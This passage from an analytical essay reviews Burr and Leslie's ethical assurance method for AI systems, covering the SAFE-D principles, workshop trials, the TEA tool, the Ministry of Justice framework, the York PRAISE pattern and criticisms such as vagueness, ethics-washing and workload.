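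Burr and Leslie treat this as a public process as well as a private one. They require participants to follow a rational procedure and take part as equals, and someone must correct power imbalances that would distort the discussion. The result is justified but still open to revision. These conditions are demanding for a meeting between a hospital's patients and its software supplier, and Burr and Leslie do not say how a team would know it had met them.

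### From a principle to a claim that someone can check

Core attributes help a team turn a broad principle into a claim it can support with evidence. A reviewer can't test explainability on its own, for example. One of its core attributes is responsible model selection, which means considering whether a model that people can understand would do the job. Leslie and colleagues give a sample claim that fits this attribute: the team compared a decision tree (a model that reaches its result through a series of simple questions) with less interpretable models, and found no gain in accuracy that would justify the loss of interpretability. An auditor can then ask for the comparison's results and the performance metrics behind them.

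Even this claim depends on a judgement as well as on figures. Suppose the decision tree is right in 84% of cases and the best of the other models in 86%. The auditor can verify both numbers, but whether two percentage points would justify using a model that nobody can interpret depends on how serious a mistake would be and who needs the explanation.

Leslie and colleagues give at least one example claim for most of their properties, and the examples vary in quality. Under timeliness, the claim that the team used only data from the previous three months is easy to check from the dates. Under interpretability, the claim is that the team held sessions with stakeholders to identify their needs, which could be true even if nobody understands the model. The claim under answerability, that developers are free to object to harmful design decisions without fear of reprisal, would be hard to prove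 with any document. Leslie and colleagues say no list of claims could be comprehensive, because the right ones depend on context.

Burr and Leslie also warn against taking a document at face value. In their example, a team claims that a group of stakeholders approved a design choice, and cites its engagement report. But the team had only sent these people letters with a week to object, and had counted silence as approval. A reviewer would have good reason to reject the report, even though it matches the claim.

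### Are the principles too vague?

A common objection to lists like SAFE-D is that nobody could disagree with them or act on them. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, made a version of this objection by comparing AI development with medicine. Many AI ethics initiatives had converged on principles much like the four classic principles of medical ethics. But AI development lacks much of what helps such principles work in medicine: common aims and fiduciary duties (duties to act in another person's interest), a professional history with its own norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Mittelstadt concluded that agreement on high-level principles can "hide deep political and normative disagreement".

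Burr and Leslie argue that the general worry misunderstands what principles are for, though they do not discuss the comparison with medicine. They agree that a principle cannot tell a team what to do by itself. In their view, principles give people a shared vocabulary for asking what could go wrong, and the practical guidance comes from what is used alongside them, such as impact assessments, regulatory guidance, legal precedent and the assurance case itself.

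This is a good answer to the charge that principles are useless. An assurance case also makes disagreement harder to hide, because a team that claims its system is fair has to write down what it means by "fair". But the reply leaves much of Mittelstadt's argument unanswered. Ethical assurance is an unproven proposal for putting principles into practice, and it does not give developers a doctor's duties or subject them to a doctor's professional discipline. Burr and Leslie borrow their account of principles from a field that has such duties and discipline, and do not ask how well it would work without them.

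The reply also leaves open what a team should do when two principles conflict. The Alan Turing Institute acknowledges that explainability can conflict with confidentiality or safety, and advises teams to find a balance. Its method has five steps: identify the relevant principles, weigh them, specify what they mean for the project, revise the results with stakeholders, and implement them. The team weighs the principles by how they "align with project goals", which is risky because a principle that obstructs the project may matter most. The team also weighs the principles before specifying them, although it can hardly tell whether two principles conflict until it knows what each requires.

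Some conflicts have practical solutions. For sensitive evidence, Burr and Leslie suggest presenting an assurance case in layers. Only people entitled to see confidential material, such as independent auditors, would have access to it, and everyone else would get a plain-language layer. This could reconcile explainability with a company's trade secrets as long as people trust the auditor. It helps less when the person who needs the explanation isn't allowed to see the information.

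The hospital triage tool raises a harder conflict. Burr and Leslie say its team should record how well the dataset represents different patients while protecting their privacy, and must therefore decide how finely to divide the data. If only a dozen patients belong to a small ethnic group, detailed figures could identify them, but merging them into a larger group could hide that the tool fails them. Two hospitals could consult their patients equally well and make opposite choices, and both choices would be justified under reflective equilibrium.

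## Who has used the method, and is there evidence that it works?

Most of the main uses of ethical assurance come from the Alan Turing Institute, where Burr and Leslie wrote the paper, or from people who have worked with them. These uses show that others have adopted parts of the method and that some people who tried it expected it to be useful, but they do not show that it makes systems fairer or safer.

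### The mental health workshops

In *Trustworthy Assurance of Digital Mental Healthcare*, Burr and Powell (2022) applied the method, which they renamed "trustworthy assurance", to technologies such as therapy apps, chatbots and software that helps psychiatrists assess patients. They chose a field with little public trust and patchy regulation. In the foreword, Cath Biddle of the charity Mind points out that many healthcare apps don't meet the definition of a medical device, so they are outside the medicines regulator's remit.

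Burr and Powell consulted students, university administrators, policymakers and regulators, developers, researchers and people who had used the technologies. The Alan Turing Institute's *Co-Designing Trustworthy Assurance*, a chapter of the same report, describes the workshops for all of these groups except students and university administrators.

Policymakers, regulators, developers and researchers attended two workshops. At the first, the organisers explained the method and asked, "What values and principles matter to you?" They did not mention SAFE-D, to avoid steering the answers. Transparency, privacy and being "evidence-based" stood out. The organisers then sorted the answers under the SAFE-D principles and concluded that most fitted, but that the principles gave too little room to patient choice and autonomy. The good fit is weak evidence for SAFE-D because the organisers did the sorting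 themselves and the categories are broad. For example, the organisers put "cost effective" under sustainability and "honesty" under three principles.

At the second workshop, two groups of participants used a prototype online tool to build assurance cases for hypothetical software that gives a psychiatrist recommendations during a consultation. One group chose fair outcomes for patients as its goal. The other chose support for the psychiatrist's professional judgement, because its members worried that early-career psychiatrists would find it hard to challenge the software. They proposed extra mentoring from a senior colleague and a positive self-evaluation by the psychiatrist as evidence that a team had dealt with this risk. The self-evaluation would be weak evidence, since people who rely too much on software may not notice that they do.

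Neither group finished its case. The Alan Turing Institute blames the time limit, the participants' unfamiliarity with the method and the difficulty of agreeing on a goal, and expects the first two to be easy to fix. But it reports that the method was hard to explain in the time available, even to people who came to both workshops. This suggests that Burr and Leslie's simplified notation is not enough to make the method accessible.

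Fifteen people answered a survey afterwards. Thirteen agreed that the method would help identify ethical risks, and 12 agreed that it would help show others that a technology is trustworthy. The rest were undecided. These first impressions are encouraging, but they come from a small group that had worked on one imaginary product and had not completed a case. Burr and Powell say their report does not offer generalisable results, and call for research to validate the method.

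The McPin Foundation, a mental health research charity, helped to run separate workshops for people who had used mental health technologies, one online and one in person. Participants read claims by a fictional development team and discussed whether each claim reassured them and what evidence they would expect to see, but they did not build assurance cases. One participant asked how a language-processing algorithm would cope with regional words, slang and cultural terms. A development team could answer that question with a test, so the exercise gives some support to Burr and Leslie's idea of active enquiry. It also suggests that lay people may find it easier to question single claims than to construct a whole argument.

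### Where argument patterns come from

The study produced two argument patterns, one for fairness and one for explainability. Burr and Powell connect them to existing law, such as the Equality Act 2010.

Burr and Leslie proposed two ways of developing such patterns. One is to look for structures that recur in real assurance cases. For example, if several teams used a similar argument in their cases about protecting human dignity in automated criminal justice decisions, later teams could start from that argument. The other is to develop patterns with stakeholders through deliberative dialogue. They accept that experts could also write patterns from the top down, but think that patterns from real cases or public deliberation would be more legitimate.

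Burr and Powell drew their patterns from themes that recurred in the workshops, which is closer to the second way. The first way requires a set of finished cases, which did not exist yet because the method had been published only that year. Even with such a set, agreement between cases would be an uncertain guide, because teams may also converge by copying one another or by choosing evidence that is easy to collect.

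Patterns would address a complaint from one developer in the survey. The developer wrote that the method is so open-ended that it is hard to know what to include, and that cases from different manufacturers may be hard to compare.

### Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance

The method is now called Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, or TEA. In *Fair by design* (2024), the team that created TEA describes it as both an open-source tool for building assurance cases and the wider framework behind the tool. The team applies TEA to the fairness of AI systems that support clinical decisions. It expects developers to be the tool's main users, although other people affected by a system can use it too.

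Burr and Leslie had suggested a tool like this in 2022. They imagined software that would let a team build its case online and open it to different groups of stakeholders. It might also show auditors only the parts relevant to them, or use a library of argument patterns to prompt a team to state which concept of fairness it was using.

The platform was still in use in January 2026. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes an assurance case that researchers built with it for an AI-enabled "digital twin" of UK airspace, a computer model that mirrors the real airspace. The project is evidence that people have adopted the tool, and it shows that the tool can handle serious technical work as well as workshop exercises. The goal of the case is to show that the model is accurate and faithful to reality. Accuracy is one of the core attributes of SAFE-D, but engineers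 were already writing assurance cases about technical properties before Burr and Leslie's paper, so the project provides little evidence about whether the method works for goals such as fairness.

### The Ministry of Justice framework

The method's most prominent use is in government. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Introduction to the MOJ AI and Data Science Ethics Framework* (2025) sets out a process for staff who design, develop or deploy data-driven technology. It combines the SAFE-D principles with a version of Burr and Leslie's project lifecycle. Teams use the core attributes of each principle to check how well their work upholds it.

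Each phase of a project has its own workshop and worksheets:

| Phase | Workshop | Other main activities |
|---|---|---|
| Design | SAFE-D identification | A "litmus test" and a stakeholder engagement worksheet |
| Development | SAFE-D reflection | A questionnaire and a stakeholder engagement worksheet |
| Deployment | SAFE-D assurance | A questionnaire and a stakeholder engagement worksheet |

The project team is responsible for completing the work and decides how often to revisit it. It can ask the ministry's data ethics team and a network of "champions" for help. It must still carry out the usual legal checks, such as data protection impact assessments.

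The Alan Turing Institute produced the framework's materials while working with ministry staff, so the framework is not evidence of independent uptake. The introduction contains instructions but no results from projects, so it shows that a government department has adopted the approach but not that anyone has benefited from it.

The framework also differs from the paper. Its introduction does not mention assurance cases, and its assurance workshop comes only in the last phase, whereas Burr and Leslie want a team to reflect, act and justify throughout the project. If a ministry team waited until the final workshop to gather its evidence, it would be doing so too late, which is also Burr and Leslie's criticism of audits.

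### A fixed pattern from York

Researchers at the University of York have developed a different way to build an ethical case. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), Porter, Habli and colleagues cite Burr and Leslie's paper among the work that extends assurance cases to ethics. They classify its approach as "bottom-up", because the people affected by a system help to design the argument. They call their own approach a hybrid, because they fix the structure in advance and stakeholders help to fill it in, check it and, if necessary, revise it. This is related work by colleagues more than independent uptake, since Burr and Leslie thank Porter and Habli for comments on drafts of their paper, and Burr and Powell list both as collaborators.

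The York pattern, known as PRAISE, has one top-level goal: that the use of the system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and context. "Ethically acceptable" means that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Four principles from medical ethics give the argument its structure:

- **Beneficence** requires the system to benefit the people it affects.
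- **Non-maleficence** requires it not to cause them unjustified harm.
- **Respect for autonomy** protects their control over their own lives.
- **Justice** requires a fair distribution of the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy.

Transparency supports all four by giving people the information they need to judge the argument.

The team begins with the first three principles and records in three matrices who benefits, who bears risk and whose autonomy the system limits. It then combines the matrices in the argument about justice, which has three stages. First, the team ensures that no group bears only risk, bears risk for a minimal benefit without compensation, or has its autonomy unduly constrained. If it cannot, Porter and colleagues assume that it should not deploy the system. Next, the team checks that the system will not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, experts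 and affected people use Rawls's reflective equilibrium to try to agree on the distribution that remains. Porter and colleagues recommend that an independent person, such as an ethicist, attend so that the most powerful participants do not dominate.

Their example is a hypothetical robo-taxi service in a city centre. The table shows some of the problems the argument about justice could expose.

| Group | Possible problem | Possible response |
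|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | They bear the risk of accidents and gain little | Increase their benefits or compensate them |
| Taxi drivers | They may lose their jobs | Retrain or redeploy them |
| Disabled passengers | They cannot use the service easily | Change the design of the vehicle or the service |
| Residents on low incomes | They may have to go further to find affordable travel | Change how the city integrates the service |

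PRAISE's fixed structure makes it harder for a team to avoid an awkward subject. Burr and Leslie's triage team could choose fairness as its goal and never write an argument about autonomy, but PRAISE would require one. The mental health workshops found that autonomy was missing from SAFE-D. A common structure would also make cases easier to compare, and the rule against deployment defines when a team must stop, which SAFE-D does not.

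However, a team that uses a template also inherits its omissions. PRAISE has no principle of responsibility, which Porter and colleagues leave for a separate argument, whereas SAFE-D includes accountability. Burr and Leslie's approach gives stakeholders more room to raise issues the experts did not think of. A team could combine the two by starting from a fixed list of subjects and letting stakeholders add to it.

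Porter and colleagues have no more evidence of benefit than Burr and Leslie. They leave real cases to future work and say it is not yet clear how to measure some of what the matrices should contain, such as constraints on autonomy.

### The paper in research on AI safety cases

Burr and Leslie's paper is also cited in research on safety cases for advanced AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 112 studies reviewed to classify the claims, arguments and evidence in such cases. Most of the researchers work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The review also includes a 2025 conference paper on evidence for AI fairness that Burr co-wrote.

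Lee and colleagues list Burr and Leslie's paper under evidence from testing and from expert judgement. They also infer that it belongs under "normative and conformance" arguments, which base claims of safety on following standards, guidelines or an organisation's principles. That label fits poorly, because Burr and Leslie's goals go beyond safety and they deny that ethical assurance is a form of compliance. Lee and colleagues warn against reading their inferred labels as the authors' intentions. They classify the paper but do not test its method.

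They found that at most 10% of the studies connect a case's claims to monitoring and governance after deployment. Burr and Leslie want an assurance case to be a "living document", but even researchers who specialise in safety cases rarely explain how to keep one up to date.

AI makes this task harder because, as Lee and colleagues point out, many applications depend on another company's model, and the application's owner may be unable to stop that model from changing. A hospital's evidence of fairness could then apply to a version of the model it no longer uses. Burr and Leslie foresaw part of this problem and suggest dividing a case into modules, with contracts that make each organisation legally accountable for the claims in its own module. To deal with changing models, these contracts would also have to require suppliers to announce updates.

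### Nimrod and the evidence for assurance cases

Burr and Leslie concede that the evidence for assurance cases in general is inconclusive. Their example of failure is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, in Afghanistan in 2006. The defence company BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. An independent review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It found that the document was full of errors and "missed the key dangers", and that producing it had become essentially a paperwork and "tick-box" exercise.

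Burr and Leslie reply that the failure was partly due to the organisation that wrote the case, since the review also questioned the ethical culture at BAE Systems. They argue that an assurance case is only one part of a wider commitment to reflection and responsible development. This is a reasonable explanation of Nimrod, but it weakens the argument for the method, which they presented as a step towards changing organisational culture from the inside. If the method works only where the culture is already good, it will be least useful to organisations with a poor culture, which need it most. It also becomes harder to tell whether a project succeeded because of the assurance case or because of the culture.

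Burr and Leslie give two explanations for the lack of evidence, both from the safety researchers Sujan and Habli. First, industries use safety cases mainly to prevent severe but rare disasters, so there are too few events to show statistically whether the cases help. Second, industries develop safety cases in such different ways that it is hard to identify which features make a difference.

Burr and Leslie expect similar problems with ethical assurance, but the first should be less serious for some ethical goals, because unequal treatment can show up in everyday use. In the invented triage example, 300 deteriorating patients were enough to reveal a large gap in sensitivity between two groups. A health service could ask some project teams to build assurance cases and others to work as usual, then compare the gaps in their finished tools. It would need many teams, because a single good or bad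 project might be due to chance. The second problem could be worse than in safety engineering, since each team chooses its own ethical goal and evidence. A shared argument pattern would make the comparison easier.

Porter and colleagues suggest more modest tests for their own pattern, which also suit Burr and Leslie's method. One is whether people can complete a case. The airspace project suggests that a technical team can, but the mental health groups did not. Another is whether the method reveals ethical issues that other methods would miss. The mental health groups raised good points about unequal access and reliance on software, but nobody compared their discussion with one held without the method. The most important test is whether the method leads to changes that make a system fairer. The workshops could not show this, because the psychiatrist's software did not exist.

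### Could it become ethics-washing?

Burr and Leslie consider the objection that an organisation could use an assurance case to make an unethical project look respectable, a practice known as ethics-washing. They admit that it would be "unsatisfying" to reply that people can misuse any tool. They argue instead that an assurance case sets out its reasoning for others to criticise, so critics are more likely to expose a weak or incomplete argument. Those critics could then press for improvements or use the law to hold the organisation to account. Burr and Leslie add that superficial claims are hard to sustain when a team has to connect its actions to its justifications at every stage of a project.

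This reply depends on somebody outside the team reading the case with the power to act on it. The mental health workshops give it limited support, because users could question a fictional team's claims but no company had to respond. One policymaker who answered the survey had seen many equality impact assessments that were "little more than a tickbox exercise". In the Ministry of Justice framework, the project team completes the process itself, and the introduction does not require an outside review. The Nimrod case also set out an argument that others could criticise, but the review judged it only after the aircraft was lost.

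### Is it too much work?

The other practical objection is that ethical assurance demands too much of small companies and public bodies. Burr and Leslie take this seriously, though they first remark that "no one said ethics was easy". They reply that the method organises work a team should already be doing, such as impact assessments, rather than adding a separate requirement at the end. The effort should also be proportionate to the risk, so a low-risk project might use the method only to guide and record its thinking. They expect argument patterns, certification schemes and better-trained auditors to reduce the work further.

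The workshops only partly support this reply. Developers said that a case would take extra effort and that business deadlines could make it hard to keep time for ethics. One policymaker thought the method was compatible with existing rules but warned that it might overlap with them and create "confusion and overload". Burr and Powell themselves recommend research into how organisations could reduce the time the method takes. One developer gave some support to the argument for patterns, saying that the use of data protection policies had risen most after their organisation began offering standard ones to start from.

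Besides lacking time, a company may see no reason to make the effort. One researcher observed that assurance may not be in the interest of profit, and the Alan Turing Institute acknowledges that it has no theory of how organisations would adopt the method. It suggests that public bodies could require an assurance case from companies that bid for contracts. This would give suppliers a strong incentive, but it would also turn ethical assurance into a compliance exercise, which Burr and Leslie say it is not. A supplier that needs the document to win a contract also has a reason to write one that merely looks convincing.
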